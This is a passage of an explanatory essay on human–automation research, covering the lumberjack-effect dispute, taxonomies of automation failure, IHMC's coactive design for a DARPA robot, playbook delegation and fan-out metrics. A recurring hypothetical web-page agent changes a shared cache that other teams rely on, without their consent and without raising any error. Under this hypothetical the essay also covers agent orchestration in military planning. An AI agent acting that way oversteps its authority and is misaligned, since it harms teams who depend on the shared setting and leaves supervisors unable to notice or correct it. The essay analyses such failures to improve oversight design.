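The crews' own opinions fitted the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. As the degree of automation rose, they reported more difficulty working with the system and more out-of-the-loop problems. The effect on their ratings of cooperation was the largest in the experiment. Partial eta-squared, which measures how much of the variation an experimental condition accounts for, was 0.41 for cooperation and 0.30 for awareness. Wickens and colleagues accused Jamieson and Skraaning of giving too little weight to evidence that did not suit them.

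Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lumberjack model predicts performance, not how people feel about it. The operators might have disliked the system because it was new to them, but professionals may also notice a risk that doesn't appear in a few test scenarios. The operators' ratings are a good reason for a designer to run further tests.

The study had only eight crews in each condition, so a real difference in how they handled the fault might not have reached statistical significance. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that the study's statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists) may have been somewhat low. They therefore added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and reported a power of 0.94. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

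This is probably their most convincing reply, but high power to detect an effect of one size does not rule out a smaller effect, and even a small delay could matter in a nuclear plant. The larger data set supports the conclusion that procedure automation did little harm when equipment broke, but it provides much less evidence about what would happen if the procedure system gave the crew a wrong instruction.

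### Kaber's critique and the evidence from professionals

The disagreement is part of a longer one about the evidence for such models. In 2018 David Kaber, whose own experiments were among the 18, was concerned that individual studies of levels of automation produced inconsistent results. He wanted researchers to move from artificial tasks towards the problems designers of real systems face. But he wanted to keep the models, because they were convenient and designers had nothing better, and he proposed making them more detailed.

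In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted much of the criticism but rejected the remedy. They argued that more detail would not help if the concepts were wrong, and that a model that predicts badly should not be kept just because there is no replacement. They also cited a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which described how several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels of automation for their cockpits. The airlines dropped these definitions because pilots combine features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in ways that don't form a single hierarchy.

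Their comparison covered the four experiments in the meta-analysis that had not used students, and their slides added the two nuclear ones. With the Halden result under the heading they gave it in 2020, it looks like this:

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff planning drone routes | Worse | No score | No effect |
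| Military staff scheduling several drones | No effect | No score | No effect |
| Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Airline pilots | Better | No score | No score |
| Participants in the EDF simulator | Better | No effect | No effect |
| Licensed crews at Halden | No score | No effect | Better |

The table contains little support for the lumberjack effect, but also few tests of it, since half of the studies have no score for performance after a failure. The pilot study has no score for a complete breakdown, but this gap is misleading because Onnasch and her colleagues cited the study as an example of the trade-off, with better routine performance and worse performance when the automation failed. The evidence from professionals is therefore mixed, and there is less of it than either side's confidence suggests.

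The effect does appear in a simplified version of plant control. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) used a simulated chemical plant that psychology students could learn to run with little training. In manual mode, participants had to take many actions a minute to keep seven processes within their limits. More automation improved performance under normal conditions but worsened situation awareness and performance when faults occurred.

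The two experiments differed in several ways, so their results don't establish that experience protects professionals from the effect. Le Blanc and colleagues tested how people responded to failing automation in a simple plant, while the Halden crews faced failing equipment in a complicated one. A useful next experiment would give licensed crews a procedure system that itself fails.

### What counts as an automation failure

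Skraaning and Jamieson took up the question of what had failed in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about it, and used three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. They proposed three main groups of failures:

- Elementary failures: the automation loses a function, for example because its power supply or a component fails.
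- Systemic failures: the automation works but its surroundings or connections lead it astray. A faulty sensor may trigger an automatic action, or the automation may operate in conditions its designers did not plan for.
- Breakdowns in interaction: the automation's design doesn't suit the people using it. It may have hidden modes, conceal its goals or have an unsuitable share of authority.

They put human and organisational mistakes, such as switching a system off by accident, outside these groups. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why the narrow definition is unsatisfactory. In both, bad sensor data led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software followed its rules, but it would be strange to say the automation had not failed.

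Other researchers wanted to change what counts as an automation failure. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification and observed that operators mainly care whether the automation does its job, whatever the cause. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), focused on what the crew can see, including cases where automation "performs as designed" and a safety event still follows. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, extended the idea to whole systems of people and machines and added that autonomy complicates matters further.

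The web-page agent is an example of this complication. When its cache change makes another team's page show out-of-date prices, the agent has competently pursued a sub-goal that nobody wanted. No component has broken, and the log records a successful edit.

The agent has lost no function, so this is not an elementary failure. It resembles the kind of systemic failure in which automation operates outside the conditions it was designed for, except that the team had not specified those conditions. The closest match is a breakdown in interaction, because the agent had authority over something that should have required the other teams' consent, and they could not see what it was trying to do. Even this match is imperfect, since a designer can examine an autopilot's share of authority before a flight, whereas this gap became apparent only when the agent chose to work on the cache.

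A much broader definition, which Sebok and Wickens favoured in 2017, would count any unexpected behaviour as an automation failure. That would include the cache change, but also a repair to the image code that the team had not thought of and welcomed. An agent that chooses its own sub-goals will often do unexpected things, and many of them are the reason for using it. Whether a sub-goal is unwanted depends on whose interests count. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses how the concept of automation failure reaches its limits as the boundaries of the system expand. The agent succeeded if the system is one web page, but it caused a fault if the system includes every page that uses the cache.

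The lumberjack effect may still apply to such cases, since a supervisor who made none of the decisions could easily lose track of them, but the experiments in this dispute did not test that. At Halden, the stuck valve prevented the procedure system from continuing, which alerted the crew to a problem, whereas the web-page agent would carry on. Participants in the meta-analysis had to take over a task that the automation had stopped doing. The agent's supervisor would instead have to realise that the agent had completed a task it should not have started, then undo the change. To test the prediction for agents, researchers would need to let one adopt an unwanted sub-goal without producing any error, and measure how long supervisors take to notice under different degrees of automation.

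## Planning a robot's footsteps by interdependence instead of levels

Some critics of levels want designers to start from what people and machines need from each other to get a job done. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), developed this idea into a design method with several colleagues. IHMC then used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency to find robots that could help after disasters. One task was to walk a humanoid robot over mud, hills and debris. The operator was far away and knew only what the robot's sensors sent back.

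### What a level tells the designer

When a robot walks over debris, either it or its operator has to decide where each foot goes, and one bad choice can make the robot fall. Levels of automation give the designer a few clear ways to assign this decision. The operator could place every footstep by hand. The robot could plan a path and wait for approval, which is level 5 on the list published in 2000, or set off unless the operator stops it in time, which is level 6. Choosing a level at least makes the designer settle whether the robot may move without consent, and the designer can explain the answer to a colleague in one sentence.

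If the designer chooses level 5, the operator has to approve a path, but the level doesn't specify what information they need to judge it. For example, a block may be loose, and the robot's camera may not show that. If eleven footsteps are good and the twelfth is on the edge of a brick, the level doesn't specify whether the operator can move that footstep or must reject the whole plan. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the robot slips halfway.

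Changing the level during the task, as in adaptive automation, does not close these gaps. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) drew on long experience with such systems and found that the main difficulty was knowing what to adjust and when, because the effects of a change on the rest of the system are hard to predict. They also cite an old point from organisation theory, that treating work purely as assigning jobs leaves out coordination.

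### Capacity and interdependence

Their alternative begins with capacity, everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. A robot that fetches a can of soda has to know where the refrigerator is, be able to open it and have enough battery charge for the trip. If it lacks any of these, it depends on help.

Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage such dependencies. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the work cannot go ahead without them. Others are soft, meaning they improve the work but are not required, such as a warning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies, though they offer this as an observation and did not measure it.

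Help can also create new dependencies. A blind person who gets a guide dog no longer has to navigate unaided, but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a robot's designer has to check after each addition whether it has changed what the person and the robot need from each other.

### An interdependence table for footsteps

The method's main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer splits the job into parts, as in an ordinary task analysis, and lists the capacities that each part requires. The columns then show possible teams. In one team the robot does the work and the operator supports it, and in the other they swap. Each party gets a colour for each capacity:

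| Colour | For the party doing the work | For the party helping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

A small table for crossing debris might look like this. The operator's inability to help with balance comes from the contest, and the other ratings are illustrative:

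| Capacity | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the shape of the ground | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Judge whether a block will hold | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Choose where each foot goes | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Take the step and keep balance | Yellow | Red | Red | Not viable |

A path through the table is a choice of performer for each row. If the robot does everything alone, nobody checks how it judges the blocks or chooses the footsteps, and it is unreliable at both. The designer can mark this path as risky and make it safer by adding the operator's help in those two rows.

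That remedy isn't available in the last row, because every path depends on the robot's balance. An operator can contribute little when the connection is delayed by at least half a second, as it was in the contest, so IHMC worked hard to make the walking software reliable.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Once the designer has chosen which kinds of help to support, the table leads to three kinds of requirement:

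- Observability: each party can see what matters about the other's state and its knowledge of the task and surroundings.
- Predictability: each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on them when planning its own.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The operator can help judge a block only if they can see it, the robot reliably asks before stepping on a doubtful block, and the operator's answer changes the path. Johnson and colleagues derive the same three requirements for a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. When that robot was unsure about an obstacle, it sent a picture to a handheld computer and asked whether it could drive through. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

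The designer should provide just enough of all three for the chosen kind of help, since too much information can be as unhelpful as too little.

IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the team's final technical report, describes the interface for footsteps. The software planned footsteps along straight lines and fitted them to a map of the ground made from laser scans. Each footstep's colour showed how dangerous it seemed. The operator could drag a ring at the end of the path to change the destination or the direction the robot faced, for example to make it walk sideways. Level 5 allows such an interface but wouldn't lead a designer to build one.

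### What IHMC learned in the contest

The first phase, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, used a simulated robot. Twenty-six teams from eight countries had to cross terrain, drive a vehicle and connect a hose, with five versions of each task. DARPA limited the data that teams could send, to encourage autonomous solutions, but IHMC accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. It won with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34. Its robot fell 12 times, so recovering from trouble contributed a lot to the high score.

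The team learned the most about automation from the hose task. They recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it so that the robot could pick up the hose by itself. But the robot could not verify its own grasp, and the script removed the operator's chance to do so, a problem already shown in the table.

After many failures, the team let the operator step through the script and preview each action. This was still too brittle, because an error meant abandoning the script and recording another. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

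Over five hose runs in the competition, the operator used 50 scripts and intervened in half of them. On average, the operator paused nine times per run to check the robot's work and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, but the operator recovered each time. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm into position, but three of the five runs would have failed without the clumsier option of controlling individual joints.

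These figures show how the operator used the system, but they don't measure how much the method contributed. No rival entered the same robot software with an interface based on levels, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their tables. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective on all three phases, notes that the schedule limited experiments and credits the method with helping the team focus its limited resources on the most critical problems.

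IHMC came second in both later phases, which used a physical robot, and completed all eight tasks of the 2015 Finals in just over 50 minutes. Some support from outside the team comes from *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017), which related the teams' results to how they controlled their robots. Its findings suggest that balancing the operator's capabilities with the robot's helped performance, as did displays that combined several sensors. But these are correlations, and the teams differed in many other ways.

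The method can also be used with more capable machines. After the Finals, IHMC worked on giving the robot more autonomy in its tasks while still designing for the operator's involvement.

### The wider case against levels

The criticism had reached the US Department of Defense before the contest began. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by independent advisers, recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. The Board found that levels could describe what was happening in a system but made poor milestones for developing one. A mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and people and computers can divide the work differently in each.

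The Board wanted the military to use autonomy more aggressively, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. But its definition of autonomy was fairly modest. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) quotes that definition, in which a system's action is either automatic or self-governing "within specified boundaries". The Board gave up levels but still assumed that autonomy is bounded and that someone sets the limits first.

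In 2013, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took up the Board's argument in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The myths are that autonomy has a single dimension, that levels are a sound basis for development plans, that autonomy is a component you can install, that autonomous systems really are autonomous, that full autonomy makes collaboration unnecessary, that machines simply replace or multiply human ability, and that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Three of the four authors worked at IHMC, so the article argues for their own approach as well as against levels.

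Its most useful distinction is between self-sufficiency (being able to manage alone) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA gave its early Mars rovers less freedom than their abilities allowed, because a mistake would have been so expensive. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than it can handle. The web-page agent, for example, was free to change the cache but had no information about who else relied on it. A single level of automation would hide this mismatch between freedom and ability.

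Michael Luck and his co-authors define autonomy as generating one's own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues also mention this definition, and treat generating goals as a form of self-sufficiency. But an agent can easily generate a goal it is poorly equipped to pursue, so choosing goals should probably be a separate dimension.

Some of their objections to levels resemble Miller's, but they also object that levels make simultaneous activities look sequential and treat doing a task as equivalent to coordinating with others. In the earlier *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues went further and claimed that function allocation, supervisory control and adaptive automation all rely on levels. This is too sweeping, since function allocation dates back at least to Fitts's list, which is 27 years older than the ten-level scale.

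A deeper objection is that function allocation relies on the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over an activity without otherwise changing the work. A household robot may do many things by itself, for instance, but its owner now has to set goals for it and monitor its progress. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made this objection in 2002, as did Christoffersen and Woods.

Woods and Erik Hollnagel also describe a "law of stretched systems", under which people use every improvement to demand more work or faster work. If the web-page agent finishes a day's work in an hour, a manager may ask for eight pages a day. The engineer then has eight sets of changes to supervise instead of the rest that automation seemed to promise.

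In 2004, Gary Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and two colleagues had set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". Johnson and colleagues relate them to coactive design roughly as follows:

| Part of coactive design | Challenges of 2004 |
|---|---|
| Observability | Reveal status and intentions; interpret signals; manage attention |
| Predictability | Make agreements beforehand; have adequate models of each other; be mutually predictable |
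| Directability | Be directable; negotiate goals |
| The approach as a whole | Treat autonomy and teamwork as collaborative |
| Not directly addressed | Control the costs of working together |

Negotiating goals is the challenge closest to an agent's choice of sub-goals, but *Coactive Design* mentions it in only one sentence, as a possible kind of mutual directability. The neglected burdens also matter for agents, because each question an agent asks takes up somebody's attention.

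Ben Shneiderman also dislikes levels, but he rejects the idea of machines as teammates and cites *Coactive Design* as an example of that idea. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, he plots human control and automation on separate axes. He places airbags at high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene, and piano playing at low automation and high human control. For complicated and poorly understood tasks, he wants both to be high.

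Shneiderman also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing left the 737 MAX's flight-control software out of the pilots' manual, which he treats as excessive automation. Letting a pilot reverse the engines' thrust in the air would be excessive human control, so aircraft have an interlock that prevents it.

The two sides disagree more about terminology than about design. IHMC's operator dragged a virtual arm into place while software worked out the joint angles, which would fit well in the high-control, high-automation corner of Shneiderman's diagram. But the interdependence table is more helpful than his diagram for working out what an operator has to see before the robot's next step.

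### The defence of levels

EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Kaber, a defender of levels, opened the 2018 exchange by noting several criticisms of them, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

Endsley, Sheridan and Wickens also took part. Endsley argued that the level of automation was still a key part of design. The Defense Science Board complained mainly about using levels to plan development, so its complaint does not necessarily refute her position, Sheridan's defence of levels as descriptions, or Wickens's predictions from the degree of automation.

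Levels also distinguish a robot that waits for approval from one that walks on unless somebody stops it. The colours in an interdependence table don't show this difference, so both robots could have identical ratings for choosing footsteps. A designer still has to choose between them, and can use a level to record the choice briefly enough for a contract or a training manual.

Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2024), in *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments*, compare levels of automation with coactive design for fighter pilots who work with uncrewed aircraft. They expect levels to work better and more efficiently in simple, stable situations, because everyone's role is clear beforehand and there is little to communicate. They expect coactive design to work better when there are many fast-changing threats, but it requires more communication and may at first be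 too reactive for time-critical tasks. They therefore suggest combining the approaches. Their argument rests on theory and an imagined mission, so it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

Designers were still building on levels of automation in 2026. *Designing by Degree* extends a NASA framework with eight levels, giving each a descriptive name and showing whether a person is in, on or out of the control loop. Experts compared three designs for an uncrewed naval vessel. Two used a uniform kind of delegation, and the third, which the experts judged the most realistic, mixed levels across the stages of a decision. This result supports using levels as a shared language, but it also supports the critics' point that one level rarely fits a whole system.

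### Redoing the analysis while an agent works

Interdependence analysis is also difficult to apply to agents, because somebody has to know the job beforehand. To fill in the table, a designer needs a task analysis, knowledge of each party's abilities and an idea of the situation. This was reasonable to expect in the robot contest, where every team knew there would be a hose, even though DARPA didn't reveal its exact position. IHMC's tables changed as the design developed, but people made those changes.

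The web-page team would have had no row for the cache, so no colour would have shown them that the agent didn't know who else used it.

The ratings can also go out of date. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 complaint that function allocation methods assumed that large amounts of human performance data were available, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. Interdependence tables need similar knowledge about both parties. A team can test a robot's grip until it trusts the rating, but an update to an agent's underlying model may make a green rating from last month doubtful.

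Replanning puts predictability most at risk. IHMC's operator could preview the next action because a script had set it in advance. An agent that measures the page after every edit can show its current plan, but other teams can't rely on that plan for long.

Overseers may still be able to rely on an agent to stop at known points. The rule that a robot asks before stepping on a doubtful block applies to any path. Requiring the web-page agent to get approval before changing any shared setting would work the same way. But Fong's robot asked only when it was uncertain, and an agent may be quite certain that a shared setting is its own. It would be safer for the server to block such changes until the other teams agree.

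The agent could redo part of the table at run time. Before acting on a new sub-goal, it could add a row stating what the work requires, who could check it and who depends on the result. For the cache, the other teams would have to see the proposed change, know when it will take effect and be able to refuse it. But the agent shouldn't choose its own colour, for the same reason that IHMC's robot couldn't be left to verify its own grasp. A person or an independent test would have to choose it. If the agent added forty rows an hour, the engineer would be back to reviewing almost everything.

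The tools for helping must also exist before they are needed. IHMC had nine months to build its draggable arms and hoses, but an agent may invent a sub-goal in seconds. The team would need general tools that suit many unforeseen changes, such as a way to hold an edit, notify the people it affects and undo it later.

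## One operator, several drones, and a division of work that changes during the task

An operator supervising several drones cannot give each the same attention throughout a mission. Two may need help in the same minute, and then none may need any for the next ten. A fixed division of work between person and machine suits only one of these situations, so researchers have long looked for ways to vary the division during the mission.

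### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In adaptive automation, the system itself changes the division of work in response to time, the operator's state or performance, or another predefined characteristic. The National Academies distinguish this from adaptable automation, which a person switches on or adjusts while the system is running.

Suppose an operator is steering one drone by hand while three others follow planned routes. Adaptive automation might take over the steering when another drone has engine trouble, when the operator has missed two messages in a row, or when their heart rate and brain activity suggest overload. With adaptable automation, the operator keeps steering until they press a button to hand over control.

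In the history by Hancock and colleagues, Parasuraman traces the adaptive approach to the computer pioneer Licklider in 1960. Later experiments found that this approach could at least partly correct some known side effects of automation, including uneven workload, complacency and reduced situation awareness.

Glenn Wilson, another contributor to the history, warns that badly timed help interferes with operators and adds to the demands on them. In a highly automated cockpit the pilot mostly watches, so a system has very little behaviour from which to detect that they need help. This is one reason for measuring heartbeats and brain activity. Operators also have to notice when a task has moved between them and the automation. In a 2006 experiment with a remotely supervised rover, Kaber and colleagues found that sounds and visual cues for the adaptive automation improved performance and reduced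 the loss of situation awareness.

Adaptable automation largely avoids that surprise, since the operator has just made the change. But the operator also has to decide what to hand over, and has to do it when they are busiest. Someone with two failing drones may not think of delegating the third. An assistance system for Apache helicopters fell between the two approaches, because pilots could negotiate with it over who did which flight tasks. In 2013, Hancock and colleagues still listed the relative merits of the two approaches as an open question.

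### Calling a play

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman favor adaptable automation. They argue that people should delegate to machines much as they delegate to other people, and they use a sports team's playbook as their model. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who all know its general pattern, work out their own moves within it.

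The supervisor can delegate all or part of a task, as in Miller's 2005 scheme, so the supervisor and the machine need the same hierarchical model of the tasks. Miller and Parasuraman also redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to tasks.

Their prototype planned missions for uncrewed aircraft. In a simplified example, a play called "inspect a bridge" might consist of choosing a drone, planning a route, flying there, taking photographs and returning. The operator calls the play, names the bridge and adds that no drone may cross the railway. The software picks the drone with the most charge, plans a route that avoids crossing the railway and chooses the camera angles. An operator with more time could open the play and choose the drone or draw the last part of the route by hand.

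A play gives the software bounded autonomy. The software can fill in the steps in thousands of ways, but every result is an inspection of that bridge within that limit.

The National Academies place playbooks on a scale of how specific the operator's instructions have to be. The scale runs from manual control to programming, in which the operator specifies every parameter, then to choosing a play, and finally to supplying only a high-level goal. The web-page agent receives only a goal. Whoever wrote the play "inspect a bridge" had already decided what kinds of step belong to an inspection, but nobody had decided this for "make this page faster". If the team had called a play such as "compress the images", the agent could have chosen the file format and picture quality, but the cache would have been outside the play. The team would also have needed to know in advance that the images were the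 problem.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple playbook in the game RoboFlag. Each participant supervised up to eight simulated robots and tried to capture the flag of an opponent with the same number of robots. Depending on the experiment, participants could call plays, steer robots by setting points on their routes, or do both.

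| Experiment | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The delegation interface against an opponent who was unpredictably offensive or defensive | The interface raised the success rate and shortened missions |
| 2 | Free use of both plays and manual control | Performance was better, but participants reported slightly more workload |
| 3 | Eight interfaces that differed in how broad a command could be and whether a play could go to one robot or several | Flexible interfaces did better with four robots, but not with eight |

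The most informative result is that the benefit disappeared with eight robots. A flexible interface requires the operator to also decide how to give each command, and with eight robots the operator may have had no attention left for that decision. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment would also fit others. Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a computer simulation of the operator's tasks, in which the differences in workload between interfaces closely matched those in the experiments.

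RoboFlag was a fair test of a changing situation because participants could not predict the opponent's tactics. But the aim of the game never changed, and the robots only carried out plays and routes. The results support delegation within a known set of tasks, but the web-page team asked its agent to do more than that.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort, which later work usually calls interaction time, is roughly the time a person needs to give the robot its next instructions.

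Their example is a robot that travels in whatever compass direction the user gives it and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is how long it usually travels before it stops. Better vision would increase its neglect time, because the robot could go around a tree by itself. Driving more slowly would also increase it, but the robot would reach its target later, so a longer neglect time does not always mean a better robot.

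The two quantities give the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Fan-out is the inverse of that share. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the same formula in a simpler form:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1, or five drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator spends 5 minutes on each of the other four and then returns to the first just as it needs attention.

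This schedule leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With these figures, four drones would keep the operator busy 80 per cent of the time and three would do so 60 per cent of the time, so five is an optimistic estimate.

Drones also rarely need help in a convenient order. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time that a drone spends waiting. It may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another drone, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed the problem. A drone also waits while the operator works out what to do, but they count that as part of interaction time. Their version of the formula is:

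fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 5 minutes of waiting, the result is 20 ÷ 10 + 1, or three drones. The formula adds those 5 minutes to the interaction time, even though the operator may be helping another drone during them. Cummings and Mitchell justify this by arguing that the interaction should already have been happening. They present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many drones a person could control.

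They applied the formula to a simulation in which one operator supervised four identical, independent aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft took off with their targets and routes already planned, and each could perform six high-level actions: flying to a target, circling, arming a weapon, firing it, assessing the damage and returning to base. The operator changed the plan when threats moved or appeared, and sometimes armed and fired the weapons. An operator who was falling behind could also ask for a later deadline. The simulation almost always granted requests made 15 minutes ahead and never granted those made at the last moment, which rewarded operators who anticipated problems.

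Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Capacity still fell by 36 per cent in a highly automated version that needed the operator only for exceptions, where there should have been few queues. Much of the limit therefore came from operators not noticing that an aircraft needed them, and a faster interface would do little to fix that.

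Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, also criticize the formula for assuming ideal conditions, in which the operator switches from robot to robot in sequence and there are no false alarms. A drone that asks for help it doesn't need takes up the operator's attention without performing any better.

Interaction time is also hard to measure, since an observer can't tell whether someone staring at a screen is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure fan-out and how long the robots stay active, then use the equation to calculate the interaction effort. This is useful for comparing two existing interfaces, but it can't help a designer predict the fan-out of a new system, because the calculation requires fan-out to have been measured already.

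Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a DARPA study of one person supervising 100 ground and air robots in an urban environment. For the plain formula to give 100, neglect time would have to be 99 times interaction time, so a robot that received one minute of attention could then be left alone for 99 minutes. A supervisor is more likely to command the robots in groups, in which case the formula should count groups instead of robots.

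### Fan-out when an agent chooses its sub-goals

Olsen and Goodrich assume that a robot has a characteristic neglect curve for each problem space, which shows how its effectiveness declines after a person stops paying attention to it. The curve changes when the problem gets harder, for example when the terrain has more trees and rocks per acre. An agent that moves from images to the cache has changed its own problem space, so a neglect time the team measured on image work no longer applies.

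The agent's performance may not appear to decline. The page may load faster every minute while the other team's prices go out of date, and an engineer who watched only the loading time would conclude that the agent could work alone indefinitely. Olsen and Goodrich describe a milder version, in which a robot moves quickly toward its target but is heading into a dead end. In their experiments, users often spotted such mistakes before the robot did. To spot the agent's mistake, the web-page team would have needed something like a map of everyone who used the cache.

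Interaction time changes as well. A drone's operator mostly needs to know where the drone is now, what state it is in and where it should go next. An agent's supervisor may also need to know what the agent has tried, what it changed and why it gave up its earlier plan, and this history grows while the agent works alone. Suppose the supervisor always needs 2 minutes, plus 9 seconds for every minute of work they missed. These figures are invented, but they give the same 5 minutes of interaction after 20 minutes of neglect:

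| Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Fan-out if interaction always took 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 11 minutes | 6.5 | 13 |
| 4 hours | 38 minutes | 7.3 | 49 |

However long this agent works alone, fan-out never reaches eight, because the reading takes up nearly all the time that the extra independence saves. Good summaries could reduce the 9 seconds and raise the limit, but the supervisor would then depend on them to mention the cache. Software teams face the same problem in practice with the load of reviewing agents' work.

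Waiting time may change the most, because an unwanted sub-goal can arise without triggering an alarm. If nobody notices for an hour, the formula with a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 5 minutes gives 20 ÷ (5 + 60) + 1, or about 1.3 agents.

The supervisor no longer controls even the number of machines. The air-defence simulation always had four aircraft, and none affected how the others flew. The web-page agent has two helpers, and all three might edit the same files. A limit on the number of helpers would be easy to enforce and would restore one of the formula's assumptions, but the agents could still edit the same files.

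### An agent that coordinates other agents

Another way to reduce the load is to put one agent in charge of the others, so that the person deals only with that agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) considers what this could mean for armed forces. Command and control is how a commander exercises authority over forces, from setting a mission's intent to adjusting it as the situation changes. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

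In their August 2026 paper, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, interviewed a dozen experts they found through personal contacts, and applied the results to five illustrative scenarios. They did no empirical testing, so the scenarios can show how something might go wrong but not how often.

In one scenario, an orchestrator agent receives the objective of a military campaign and divides the planning among sub-agents. One handles supplies, another strikes and a third intelligence collection. Each returns a valid plan, but the plans may assume different force positions and timetables. For example, the supply plan may deliver fuel to a unit on Tuesday, while the strike plan has that unit leaving on Monday. Tests of each sub-agent alone would find nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when the orchestrator combines their plans.

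Previously, staff officers would have coordinated the plans and checked them as they talked to each other. According to Richard and colleagues, that check disappears when the orchestrator takes over the coordination. The loss is easy to overlook because checking may never have been a separate task in anyone's job description. A function allocation that listed only "coordinate the plans" would show the work moving from people to a machine, but not the loss of the check.

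Fan-out doesn't reflect this problem either, because it is calculated from the time each machine needs, on the assumption that the machines are independent. A commander could spend 5 minutes on each of the three plans and correctly find each one sound. To find the conflict, they would have to compare the plans in pairs, and the number of pairs rises from three with three plans to 45 with ten.

Human staffs also produce plans that contradict each other, and the paper doesn't compare how often staffs and agents do this. An orchestrator might catch conflicts that tired officers miss. The argument is strongest as a warning to test the whole system, including the coordination between sub-agents, before concluding that three reliable sub-agents make a reliable planner.

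In another scenario, an agent changes priorities across several levels of command without waiting for an instruction. It may be responding to new intelligence, as its users want, or it may have misread the commander's intent, and the new priorities can look identical in both cases. These priorities create new tasks for units further down, so the commander may see the consequences of a mistake several steps removed from its cause. With adaptive autonomy at this scale, one changed sub-goal can redirect many people.

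A supervisor may also have to reconstruct what happened under a previous supervisor. In a naval scenario, the system maintains a picture of the situation at sea across watches. The officer who takes over gets its observations and inferences without labels to distinguish them, so a ship that radar detected could look the same as one the system presumes is still there. Under current practice, nobody would retest the system because its software version hasn't changed, even though the information it has stored may affect how it behaves.

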